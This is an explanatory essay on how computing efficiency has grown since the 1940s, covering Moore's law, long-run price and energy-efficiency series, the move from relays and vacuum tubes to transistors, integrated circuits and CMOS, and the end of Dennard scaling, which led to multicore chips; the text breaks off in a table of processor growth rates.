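# How computing keeps getting more efficient, and what that implies for the cost of AI reasoning

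## Measuring the efficiency of computing, and its long record

Computing efficiency is the amount of useful computation people get for a given amount of money, energy or hardware. Since the 1940s it has grown roughly exponentially, by a factor of many billions in total. This growth continued as computers moved from vacuum tubes to separate transistors and then to integrated circuits. More than once, an established way of building computers (a paradigm) hit a physical, engineering or economic barrier that slowed its improvement. Running a large AI model takes a great deal of computation, so the price of an answer depends on how fast computation gets cheaper and on how much of it the answer requires.

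### Four measures

The best-known measure of progress is the number of transistors (the electrical switches that make up a processor) on a chip. Transistors are easy to count, but their number doesn't measure how much work the chip does. A chip with twice as many transistors may run a given program less than twice as fast.

Price-performance is the number of computations per second that a dollar of hardware provides. A computer works for years after its purchase, so the cost of a single computation also depends on how long the machine lasts, how many hours a day it runs and what it costs to operate.

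Energy efficiency is the number of computations per joule. Historical studies usually give it per kilowatt-hour, which is 3.6 million joules; the growth rate is the same in either unit.

The last measure, the computation needed per task, falls when methods improve. If a programmer finds a way to sort a database with a tenth of the arithmetic, the job costs a tenth as much on the same computer. Such gains multiply with gains in hardware, because the cost of a task is the number of computations it needs times the cost of each. If better methods halve the number of computations and better chips cut the cost of each to a third, the task costs a sixth of what it did.

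Most authors report growth as a doubling time. A doubling time of T years means growth by a factor of 2^(1/T) a year, or 2^(10/T) a decade, so small differences in T have large effects over time. Two figures for energy efficiency discussed below are 1.57 years and 2.6 years. At 1.57 years, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.56 a year and about 83-fold in a decade. At 2.6 years, it grows by a factor of 1.31 a year and about 14-fold in a decade. Lengthening the doubling time by about a year therefore reduces the gain by a factor of nearly six over ten years and 33 over twenty.

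### Moore's law

The most famous trend in computing began as a forecast about manufacturing costs. Gordon Moore made it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), when he was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and integrated circuits, which combine many components on one piece of silicon, were a few years old. Putting more components on a piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But it also makes a faulty component more likely, and past some point the growing share of rejected chips pushes the cost per component back up. Moore calculated that components were cheapest in 1965 when a circuit had 50 of them, and observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975.

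Moore had little evidence. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points representing circuits that appeared between 1959 and 1964.

Ten years later, Moore, by then at Intel, analyzed what had driven the trend. By the annual doubling rule, complexity should have risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines and spacing, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Cleverness had contributed the most, but the densest memory designs of 1975 had so little empty space left that Moore allowed it at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow, by the end of the decade, to a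 doubling about every two years.

That revised rate held up well. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) gives a doubling time of about 1.8 years for the transistor counts of microprocessors from 1971 to 2006. It also points out that Moore never said computing performance doubles every 18 months, which is the popular version of his law.

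Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, is an economic trend rather than a law of physics. Moore originally tracked the component count at which manufacturing is cheapest, and he expected it to keep rising for economic reasons. In 1975 he argued that defects on a chip would keep falling for as long as the reduction had "sufficient economic merit to justify the effort". Koomey's slides, *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (2010), likewise describe the law as a matter of chip-production economics, not physical limits. The trend is also partly self-fulfilling, because engineers in the industry used Moore's law as the benchmark for their own rate of innovation, as the management scholar Ethan Mollick explained in work cited by Koomey and colleagues. It can last as long as companies find it worth paying for, and it can slow before chips reach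 a physical limit.

### The price of computation since 1850

Moore's law describes the number of components in one computing paradigm. The standard long-run series on the cost of computation itself comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he compiled prices and performance figures for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006, and compared them all with a person working by hand. He defined one unit of computing power as the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

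No single test suits both an adding machine and a Pentium, so Nordhaus linked several. For machines before about 1944, he used the time they took to add. For mid-century machines, he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed, memory size and the length of the numbers a machine handles at once. For recent decades, he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers run on every machine. To convert purchase prices into a cost per computation, he assumed a 10 percent real interest rate, 10 percent annual depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and he added estimates of operating costs.

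An index that spans a factor of a trillion could easily drift as one test replaces another. Nordhaus checked for this with an experiment in which a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. By that direct test, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper, compared with 410 billion times by the chained index.

Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation, and of about 73 trillion relative to wages. Almost all of this came after the Second World War. Nordhaus found that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s improved on the skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten. As late as 1946, in a contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five. In the regression,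 the yearly fall in price before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trend most likely changed in 1944, though the data are not precise enough to rule out the years on either side.

Nordhaus gives growth rates in natural logarithms, which makes them look smaller than ordinary percentages. His rate of 45.1 percent a year for 1945–1955 means growth by a factor of e^0.451, or about 1.57, each year, which is an ordinary growth rate of 57 percent. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by his rate, or 0.693/0.451, which is about 1.5 years.

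The postwar pace varied widely. Price-performance took more than three years to double between 1975 and 1985, but less than one year in the following decade. Nordhaus could not determine the timing or cause of the slowdown he saw in the 1960s and 1970s. His figures for the early machines are rough because he considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940.

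The choice of test also matters for recent decades. On one set of personal-computer benchmarks, performance per dollar grew at a logarithmic rate of 52 percent a year from 1992 to 2002, compared with 62 percent on Nordhaus's index. Official US price indexes for computers fell even more slowly. Nordhaus attributes this partly to statisticians pricing components rather than the work a machine does, and partly to computers including much that doesn't perform computation. For example, in late 2005 a Dell desktop costing $809 contained a processor worth $218.

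Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this approach to 2022. They compared the prices of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers, with their scores on an industry benchmark, SPEC. The benchmark gives four scores because it tests whole-number and fractional arithmetic separately, and for each it measures both how quickly a machine finishes one job and how many jobs it completes in a given time. Their percentages are base-10 logarithms, so they need even more care than Nordhaus's. A decline in cost of "19.5 percent" a year is actually a fall of 36 percent, which doubles the computation per dollar in about a year and a half. The table converts both studies to the same terms.

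| Series | Period | Growth in computation per dollar, a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, whole machines | 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| | 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| | 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| | 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| | 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| | 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs, average of four scores | 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 years |
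| | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, graphics processors | 2006–2015 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years |

The two studies do not form one continuous curve, because one covers computer prices and the other chip prices. Coyle and Hampton also chose their break points themselves instead of estimating them from the data. They set one at 2005, just after engineers could no longer shrink transistors without raising the power a chip drew per unit of area, and the other at 2015 to make the periods about equal in length. Their figures show that progress per dollar was slower after 2015 than before it, but not when the slowdown began.

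The results behind the near-standstill in the CPU row also vary widely with the measure used. Computation per dollar still doubled every six to seven years after 2015 when measured by the number of jobs a machine completes. But when measured by the time to finish one job in fractional arithmetic, the cost of computation rose by about 15 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up the price of chips good at such arithmetic, and that pandemic shortages may have added to the increase.

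Meanwhile, a growing share of the world's computing had moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally meant for rendering images that do many calculations in parallel. How much the overall pace slowed depends on the size of that share. Coyle and Hampton had no data on quantities, so they tried several assumptions. Between 2015 and 2022, computation per dollar doubled about every 16 years if GPUs made up 5 percent of computing by the end of the period, and every 3.6 years if they made up half. When they weighted GPUs by their share in the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the doubling time was about five years. For users who could move their work to GPUs, the price of computation kept falling at a fair rate, though more slowly than at the turn of the century.

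### Computations per kilowatt-hour

The main record of energy efficiency builds on Nordhaus's data. Koomey and colleagues extended his performance figures and combined them with power data to calculate computations per kilowatt-hour, which is the number of computations a machine can perform in an hour at full load divided by the kilowatt-hours it consumes in that hour. Power figures for early machines came from US Army surveys from the 1950s and 1960s. The researchers measured other old computers themselves, at Microsoft's archive, at a national laboratory and, according to a 2010 talk by Koomey, in his in-laws' basement. The sample runs from ENIAC, the vacuum-tube machine that the US War Department unveiled in February 1946, through mainframes to the personal computers and servers of 2009.

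Over that whole span, efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Vacuum-tube computers improved faster than the average, doubling in efficiency every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958. Efficiency then jumped as transistors replaced tubes, and from 1959 to 1961 the most and least electricity-intensive computers on the market differed about a hundredfold. Progress was slower in the era of separate transistors. The efficiency of personal computers doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009.

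Progress slowed after 2000, which the six-decade average doesn't show. Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, reanalyzed the 2011 data and found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years in that later period. He traces the slowdown to the same change in how transistors scale that Coyle and Hampton used to place their first break. New data from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched the slower rate almost exactly. Supercomputers improved somewhat faster. Koomey, in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, reports that their efficiency doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019, whether measured for the top machine, the top tenth or the full list.

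All these rates describe efficiency at peak output, but most machines seldom run at full capacity. Koomey and AMD's Sam Naffziger wrote in Electronic Design in 2016 that computers typically do so only 1 to 2 percent of the time. Otherwise they are idle, asleep or switched off, and what matters is how little power they draw. Koomey and Naffziger proposed a second metric, typical-use efficiency, which divides an index of a machine's maximum computing output by an index of its average power use over a year. By this metric, the efficiency of AMD's laptops doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, much faster than at peak output. Koomey and Naffziger expected the faster pace to be temporary, because once idle power is close to zero, short bursts of full-speed work again dominate energy use. Peak-output efficiency remains the better guide for machines that are busy most of the time, such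 as those of the large data-centre operators.

Neither metric measures total electricity use. Koomey and colleagues observe that in the era of the personal computer, performance per machine and computations per kilowatt-hour both doubled about every year and a half. As a result, users got more computation from the efficiency gains, while a computer at full load drew about as much power as before. The number of personal computers also doubled about every three years between 1980 and 2008.

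The Coyle and Hampton series stops in 2022 and Koomey's supercomputer series in 2019, so neither supplies a rate for 2025 or 2026.

### S-curves and the law of accelerating returns

Progress in a single technology is usually described as an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then levelling off as the technology nears its limit. The curve is often modelled with the logistic function, y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the limit, k is the initial growth rate and m is the time at which y reaches half of L. Well before m, the curve is almost identical to an exponential with growth rate k, so an observer at that stage cannot determine the limit from the data.

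A succession of S-curves can still produce lasting exponential growth. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the last, and a new one takes over every 20 years. Efficiency then doubles about every two years over the long run, even if each technology stalls for a while before its successor arrives.

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil has made the fullest case that computing works this way, and that it does so for a reason. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, the methods produced by one stage are used to create the next, so progress builds on itself and its results grow exponentially. A particular paradigm supplies the growth "until the method exhausts its potential", and then a paradigm shift lets it continue.

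Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and divided them into five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, Moore's law describes only the fifth. The curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

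Kurzweil explains the shape of the trend with a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Both therefore grow exponentially. He then adds N, the amount society spends on computation, which rises exponentially as computers become more useful. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to N times V, so its percentage growth rate rises with spending. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth.

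Kurzweil relies on incentives to explain why a successor should appear when a paradigm fails, because the model does not explain it. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he writes that the pressure to find a new technology increases as the limits of the current one come into view. His example is the vacuum tube. When engineers could no longer shrink it and keep the vacuum, transistors came along, which were not simply smaller tubes.

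He also answers the common objection that exponential growth always exhausts its resources, as rabbits in Australia eventually run out of food. In the 2001 essay, he argues that an evolutionary process draws on two resources, both relatively unbounded. One is the increasingly powerful tools that each stage provides for the next. The other is the variety of the surroundings, which in technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow as the sixth paradigm. He calculated that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. He accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but he did not expect it to come near that limit in this century.

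## From relays and vacuum tubes to integrated circuits

The last four of Kurzweil's five paradigms, from relays to integrated circuits, are different ways of making and connecting switches. A digital computer stores numbers as patterns of on and off and calculates by using some switches to control others. The cost of a computation therefore depends on how fast the switches are, how much power they draw, how often they fail and how much work it takes to wire them together.

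### From relays to vacuum tubes

A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. Current in a coil magnetizes an iron core, which pulls a hinged iron plate towards it, and the plate pushes metal contacts together. When the current stops, a spring opens them again. Switching takes milliseconds because metal has to move. IBM's manual on relays recommended electrical pulses at least twice as long as a relay's rated operating time, because small errors in adjusting the gap or the contacts changed its speed.

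In a vacuum tube, only electrons move. A heated electrode, the cathode, gives off electrons, which cross the vacuum to a positively charged plate. A wire grid between the two can switch the current on or off in microseconds, because a negative voltage on the grid repels the electrons and stops the current.

The US Army commissioned ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer, in 1943 to calculate firing tables, which list the angle at which to set a gun for each range. Each table required calculating many trajectories. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) reports that a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to compute a 60-second trajectory, while the differential analyzer, a mechanical analog machine, took 15 minutes and ENIAC took 30 seconds. *Faster, Faster*, a chapter of Paul Ceruzzi's *Reckoners*, puts ENIAC at about 500 times the speed of computers built from relays and other electromechanical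 parts.

The flip-flop, a pair of vacuum tubes of which only one conducts at a time, dates from 1919, and by the 1940s physicists widely used such circuits to count cosmic rays. Computers had to be more reliable than these counters, which could miss an occasional particle, because a single lost digit can spoil a whole calculation. Many engineers doubted that thousands of tubes could work together reliably. ENIAC's designers tested their components rigorously and ran them below their normal current, voltage and power. They also represented digits by the presence or absence of a pulse, so variations in its strength did not matter.

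Faster switches made supplying instructions the new bottleneck. Punched tape, which fed instructions to many relay machines, would have left ENIAC's circuits idle most of the time. Its operators wired in each program with cables, which took at least a day, so a relay computer could still be the better choice for short problems. In its chapter on Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, *Reckoners* quotes the writer Edmund Berkeley, who in 1949 called the Bell relay computer "probably the best mechanical brain" made up to the end of 1947.

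In his Nobel lecture, *Turning Potential into Realities* (2000), Jack Kilby, who built the first integrated circuit, dates the first use of a tube as a switch in a calculating machine to 1939. Manufacturers were delivering large electronic computers commercially by 1950, according to the Ballistic Research Laboratories' *Analysis and Trends* (1961). Wartime money helped the technology go from first demonstration to commercial sale in about 11 years. The Army's contract for ENIAC grew from $61,700 to about $487,000.

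### Heat, tube failures and the transistor

ENIAC had about 18,000 tubes, and one failed every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum's *ENIAC tube change*. That works out to one failure per tube every 50 to 100 years of operation, which is an excellent record. But a machine's average time between failures is roughly that of a single part divided by the number of parts, so a computer with ten times as many equally good tubes would have broken down every two and a half to five hours.

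It would also have drawn nearly two megawatts. Kilby puts ENIAC's power use at 174 kilowatts. Much of that kept the cathodes hot, and almost all of it ended up as heat in the room. Weik describes long breakdowns and short error-free runs during ENIAC's first years at the Army's proving ground in Maryland. The crews did not get these problems under control until early 1949. Kilby writes that by the end of the war, the cost, bulk and unreliability of tubes already clearly limited electronic systems.

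Bell Labs built the first transistor, the vacuum tube's successor, in December 1947 and unveiled it the next year. The first type used in computers, the bipolar transistor, has three layers of a semiconductor such as germanium or silicon. Impurities give the outer layers a surplus of electrons and the thin middle layer a shortage, or the reverse. A small current into the middle layer lets a much larger one flow between the outer layers. The transistor needs neither a vacuum nor a hot cathode, which removes the tube's main source of heat and a common cause of failure.

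Early transistors were hardly cheaper than tubes, according to *Semiconductor Logic Technology in IBM*, a 1981 company history by Rymaszewski, Walsh and Leehan. IBM adopted transistors in the mid-1950s because they lasted longer and ran cooler. Cooler parts can be placed closer together, and the shorter wires make the circuit faster. IBM also studied two alternatives for logic circuits, the tunnel diode and the parametric amplifier. Each had only two terminals, so nothing isolated its output from its input, and IBM eventually abandoned both for that use. By the early 1960s, about 13 years after its first demonstration, the transistor had made tube computers obsolete.

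The gain in energy efficiency is easiest to see in a single operation. ENIAC performed 5,000 additions a second and drew 174,000 watts, so each addition used about 35 joules, or 0.029 additions per joule. The table compares ENIAC with IBM's 608, a transistor calculator from 1957, and Intel's 4004, an early microprocessor (a processor on a single chip).

| Machine | Switch | Additions a second | Power | Additions per joule |
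|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | Vacuum tubes | 5,000 (ten digits) | 174 kW | 0.029 |
| IBM 608, 1957 | Separate transistors | 4,500 (nine digits) | about 2 kW | about 2 |
| Intel 4004, 1971 | Integrated circuit | about 1,200 (eight digits) | up to 1 W | about 1,200 |

None of the later machines added faster than ENIAC. The 608 was nearly as fast on about a ninetieth of the power, and the 4004 was slower than either but used only one watt. From ENIAC to the 4004, additions per joule rose about 41,000-fold in 25 years. That is a doubling every 1.6 years, close to Koomey's long-run average.

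The comparison is rough. ENIAC could do several additions at once, which the table does not include, and the figure for the 4004 leaves out the memory chips and power supply that a working system needs. If a complete system had drawn five times as much power as the processor, the doubling time would be 1.9 years.

### The tyranny of numbers

Transistors made larger machines practical, but circuits still needed resistors, capacitors and diodes, each made separately and each with two or more leads. Workers had to join all these parts by hand, which raised costs, slowed production and added possible points of failure (Los Angeles Times, 2000).

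In 1957 Jack Morton, a vice president of Bell Labs, called this problem the "tyranny of numbers", according to Kansas State University's *Integrated Circuits (Part 1)*. Part of the problem was the joints between different materials, which better transistors could not fix. If a machine has 100,000 joints and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being bad, the chance that all of them are good is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37 percent. With a million joints of the same quality, it falls to about 0.005 percent.

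Engineers proposed several solutions in the 1950s. Some wanted to make all components the same size and shape, so that machines could assemble them. Others wanted to deposit resistors and wiring as thin films and then attach ordinary transistors. A more radical group hoped to find new materials that could do the work of a whole circuit.

Kilby joined Texas Instruments (TI) in May 1958 and took another approach. Silicon resistors and capacitors cost more than ordinary ones and performed worse. But if every component were made of the same material, a manufacturer could form them all in one piece instead of assembling them. He wrote the idea in his notebook on July 24 and had a working germanium circuit on September 12.

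Kilby's circuit put the components in one block, but fine wires attached by hand still connected some of them. The planar process, which Jean Hoerni developed at Fairchild, removed the need for these wires. Many earlier transistors had contacts on different surfaces, which made them very hard to connect on a chip. Hoerni formed all the layers from the top of a flat silicon wafer and left them covered with insulating silicon oxide. His colleague Robert Noyce then ran metal lines across the oxide that touched the silicon only through small openings. Photolithography, a kind of photographic printing, sets the pattern of these openings and lines, so a manufacturer can add components without adding handwork, because all the connections on a wafer are made in the same few steps.

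At first, many engineers expected the idea to fail. Fewer than 10 percent of the transistors made in 1959 worked properly. If failures were independent, fewer than one in 100,000 circuits with five transistors would work. But components on a chip go through the same process side by side, so their faults are not independent. Rymaszewski and colleagues describe another benefit of making components together. When the process drifted, the resistances on a chip all changed by about the same proportion, so designers could use circuits that depended only on the ratios between them.

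Getting from a working device to volume production was slow. In *Need for miniaturization and invention of the silicon integrated circuit*, a talk about his years at TI, Charles Phipps (2008) recalled that the company sold two to six units a month of its first evaluation circuit in 1960. The US Air Force paid for a pilot production line and a demonstration machine, which TI delivered in 1961. In 1962 TI won the contract for 13 kinds of circuit for the guidance system of the Minuteman II missile. The work took up all its design engineers and disrupted production of its other circuits through much of 1963. Customers typically put a new transistor into production within four to six months, while an integrated circuit could take several years. TI's integrated-circuit business had five department heads in its first five years and made large losses while the transistor departments made profits.

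Kilby credits the Minuteman missile and the Apollo moon program with turning opinion in favor of integrated circuits. A few companies put them in commercial equipment in 1964, and worldwide sales reached $158 million in 1966. By the late 1960s, about ten years after the first demonstration, most engineers accepted that the technology would last. Silicon transistors and photolithography already existed when the wiring problem became pressing in the mid-1950s, but integrated circuits did not.

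Once production was reliable, progress was fast. In one family of IBM chips, the number of circuits per chip rose from about 10 in 1970 to between 1,000 and 2,000 in 1980, doubling every 1.3 to 1.5 years.

### From bipolar to CMOS mainframes

Engineers also had to choose between bipolar and field-effect transistors for their chips. In a field-effect transistor, a voltage on an insulated electrode, called the gate, attracts charge in the silicon beneath it and opens a path for current. Field-effect transistors were slower than bipolar ones, but they were easier to make and took up less space, and by 1981 they had taken over microprocessors and the main memories of computers.

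Complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) circuits, which Fairchild engineers described in 1963, pair two opposite types of field-effect transistor. When the circuit is at rest, one of the two is off, so substantial current flows only during switching. The fast bipolar circuits in mainframes instead steered a constant current along one path or another, so they gave off heat even when idle.

By 1990, one such chip contained 10,000 to 20,000 logic gates (small groups of transistors) and gave off 20 to 30 watts of heat, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*. The largest machines packed many of these chips together and needed water cooling. *IBM's S/390 G5 Microprocessor Design* (Slegel, Averill and colleagues, 1999) describes a 1998 CMOS chip that gave off about the same heat, 25 watts, but held an entire mainframe processor with 25 million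 transistors. Transistors shrank over those eight years, which accounts for part of the difference.

Heat made bipolar machines hard to improve, but their price was at least as strong a reason to replace them. *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021) compares a typical $1.5 million bipolar system of the early 1990s with a $10,000 computer based on Intel's 486, a CMOS chip. The mainframe was about twice as fast at 150 times the price, so it gave one seventy-fifth as much processing per dollar, though it also had much faster connections to memory and other equipment. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, CMOS mainframes cost about a tenth as much to produce as bipolar ones.

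The first CMOS mainframes were much slower than the bipolar machines they were meant to replace. IBM announced its last bipolar mainframe in 1993 and its first CMOS mainframe in 1994. Shortly before the CMOS launch, Tech Monitor reported that the new processor was about 70 percent as fast as one from 1982. IBM planned to link as many as 192 of the new processors for work that could be divided among them, and it kept selling bipolar machines to customers who needed faster processors. It expected CMOS to double in speed every two years and catch up with bipolar by the late 1990s.

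IBM met that forecast. In June 1997 it introduced its G4 series, whose top model exceeded the capacity of its largest bipolar system, and announced the end of bipolar development, as Nextgov's *IBM rolls out new CMOS products* (1997) reported. IBM had taken three years from its first CMOS model to catch up with its older bipolar machines.

CMOS processors took longer to catch up with the fastest bipolar machines. Hitachi combined bipolar and CMOS transistors on the same chip, and its 1995 machines ran three to four times as fast as single-chip CMOS processors. At IBM's pace of one doubling every two years, closing that gap would take 3.2 to 4 years. In 1998 Tech Monitor put IBM's fastest G5 processor at about 150 million instructions a second, against 140 to 150 million for Hitachi's. According to the Japanese museum, IBM caught up in 1999.

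In this case, the successor existed long before the barrier became pressing. CMOS was about 30 years old when it entered IBM's mainframes, and IBM's laboratory in Böblingen, Germany, had begun developing it in the early 1980s. Hitachi's choice gave it three or four good years in the market for the most powerful machines. After 2000, Hitachi bought CMOS chips from IBM.

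## The power limit of the mid-2000s

After mainframes moved to CMOS, almost every kind of computer depended on the same type of transistor. Engineers could reliably improve it by making it smaller. Around 2004, shrinking it stopped bringing much higher speeds because chips could no longer get rid of the extra heat.

### Dennard's scaling rules

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a field-effect transistor without changing how it behaves. An engineer divides the voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, by the same factor k, and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and charge moves through the transistor at the same speed. The current falls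 by a factor of k.

Capacitance, the charge a part stores per volt, is proportional to the part's area divided by the thickness of its insulator. The shrink divides the area by k² and the thickness by k, so it divides the capacitance C by k. To switch the next transistor, a circuit has to move a charge CV with a current I, which takes time proportional to CV/I. The voltage V and the current I are also divided by k, so the switching time becomes (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k), or 1/k of what it was, and the circuit can run k times as fast.

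Each time a CMOS circuit charges and discharges its capacitance, it turns an energy of CV² into heat. If the chip's clock ticks f times a second and the circuit switches in a fraction a of those ticks, its power is

P = aCV²f

The shrink divides C by k and V² by k², while the faster clock multiplies f by k. Power per transistor therefore falls by a factor of k². But k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so power density, or heat per square millimeter, does not change.

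Shrinking a transistor by a factor of k = 1.4 roughly halves its area. Its power falls to 1/1.4 × 1/1.96 × 1.4, or 51 percent of what it was. The same piece of silicon then holds almost twice as many transistors, each 40 percent faster, and gives off no more heat.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with k = 5 by comparing a commercial transistor 5 micrometers long with one of 1 micrometer. After they rescaled the axes, the electrical curves of the two nearly matched. They also found that the time signals take to cross a wire and the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off do not scale. Signals take as long to cross a wire as before because wires become thinner as well as shorter, which raises their resistance.

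### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially but does not stop completely, and the rate of the fall depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Engineers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor turns on weakly and switches slowly. A lower threshold is closer to zero, the gate voltage when the transistor is off, so more current leaks through in that state.

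Suppose a transistor's current falls tenfold for every 0.1 volts below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 volts, a switched-off transistor passes one ten-thousandth of the current it passes at the threshold. Shrinking the transistor by a factor of 1.4 lowers the threshold to 0.29 volts and raises the fraction to about 1 in 700. A second shrink lowers the threshold to 0.2 volts and raises the fraction to about 1 in 110, which is about 90 times the original fraction.

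Cooling the chip by the same factor would keep leakage in proportion, but a single shrink by a factor of 1.4 would require cooling it to about −60 °C. Dennard and colleagues noted that cooling would also change the current through switched-on transistors, which would upset the other rules. They concluded that designers had to accept the leakage. In 1974 it mattered mainly for memory chips, which store data as small charges that can drain away.

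Thirty years later, the thinnest layers in a transistor were only five or six atoms thick, and current leaked through them too. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* quotes IBM's Bernard Meyerson as saying, "Classical scaling is dead." Designers in 2011 aimed to keep leakage to 25 percent of a chip's total power, but in some fast chips it reached 50 percent, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of a standard textbook by John Hennessy, David Patterson and Christos Kozyrakis.

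If the voltage cannot fall, the same shrink still cuts capacitance by a factor of 1.4 and lets the clock run 1.4 times as fast. At that higher speed the two changes cancel out, so each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, and power density doubles. The table also shows what happens if engineers keep the clock speed the same.

| Effect of one shrink, k = 1.4 | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
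|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 1.96 | × 1.96 | × 1.96 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Energy per switching | × 0.36 | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.51 | × 1 | × 0.71 |
| Power density | × 1 | × 1.96 | × 1.4 |

Even at a constant clock speed, a chip running all its transistors would produce 40 percent more heat per unit of area each time the transistors shrank. Designers now put more transistors on a chip than they can run at once and call the idle part dark silicon.

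The energy row explains much of the slowdown in computations per joule. If manufacturers shrink transistors by a factor of 1.4 every two years, the energy needed to switch a transistor halves every 1.4 years while voltage falls, but only every 4.1 years if voltage stays fixed. Koomey found that computations per joule doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. A figure between the two is plausible because voltage did not stop falling all at once and designers found other ways to save power.

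### From faster clocks to more cores

In practice, chipmakers had never kept power constant. They raised clock speeds by almost 40 percent a year between 1986 and 2003, while shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 every two years would account for only 18 percent a year. Much of the rest came from designs that did less work in each clock cycle. Intel's 386 processor of the 1980s used about 2 watts. By 2004, Intel's projections showed that power density would soar if clock speeds kept rising. *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018) reproduces these projections.

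In May 2004 Intel canceled its next Pentium 4, code-named Tejas, and a related server chip called Jayhawk, both due in 2005. Instead, eWeek reported, the company moved up its plans for chips with two cores. Each core is a complete processor that runs its own instructions. Sun Microsystems had made the same choice a month earlier, when it dropped its UltraSparc 5, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*.

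Clock speeds have hardly increased since. The fastest processor in the textbook's series ran at 3.2 gigahertz in 2003 and at about the same speed in 2022. Newer chips can exceed 5 gigahertz, but only briefly before they get too warm. At the growth rate of the 1990s, the 2022 chip would have run at more than 1,000 gigahertz.

Two slower cores can do more work per watt than one fast core. If an engineer lowers both the voltage and the clock speed of a core by 15 percent, its switching power falls to 0.85³, or 61 percent, of the original. Two such cores use 23 percent more power than the original core and can do 70 percent more work, but only if the program can keep both of them busy.

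Gene Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction s of a program's running time on one core has to run in sequence, and the rest divides perfectly among n cores, the speedup is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a program needs 100 seconds on one core, and 10 of those seconds are sequential work. Eight cores cut the other 90 seconds to 11.25, so the program takes 21.25 seconds and runs 4.7 times as fast. On 64 cores it runs 8.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. A single core eight times as fast would finish in 12.5 seconds, because it would speed up the sequential part too.

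A faster core also speeds up existing programs without any changes, whereas programmers often have to restructure a program before it can run faster on several cores. The switch to multicore chips therefore moved part of the work of making programs faster from chipmakers to software developers.

The next table gives the textbook's growth rates for processor performance, measured with SPEC's whole-number programs. The doubling times follow from the rates.

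| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
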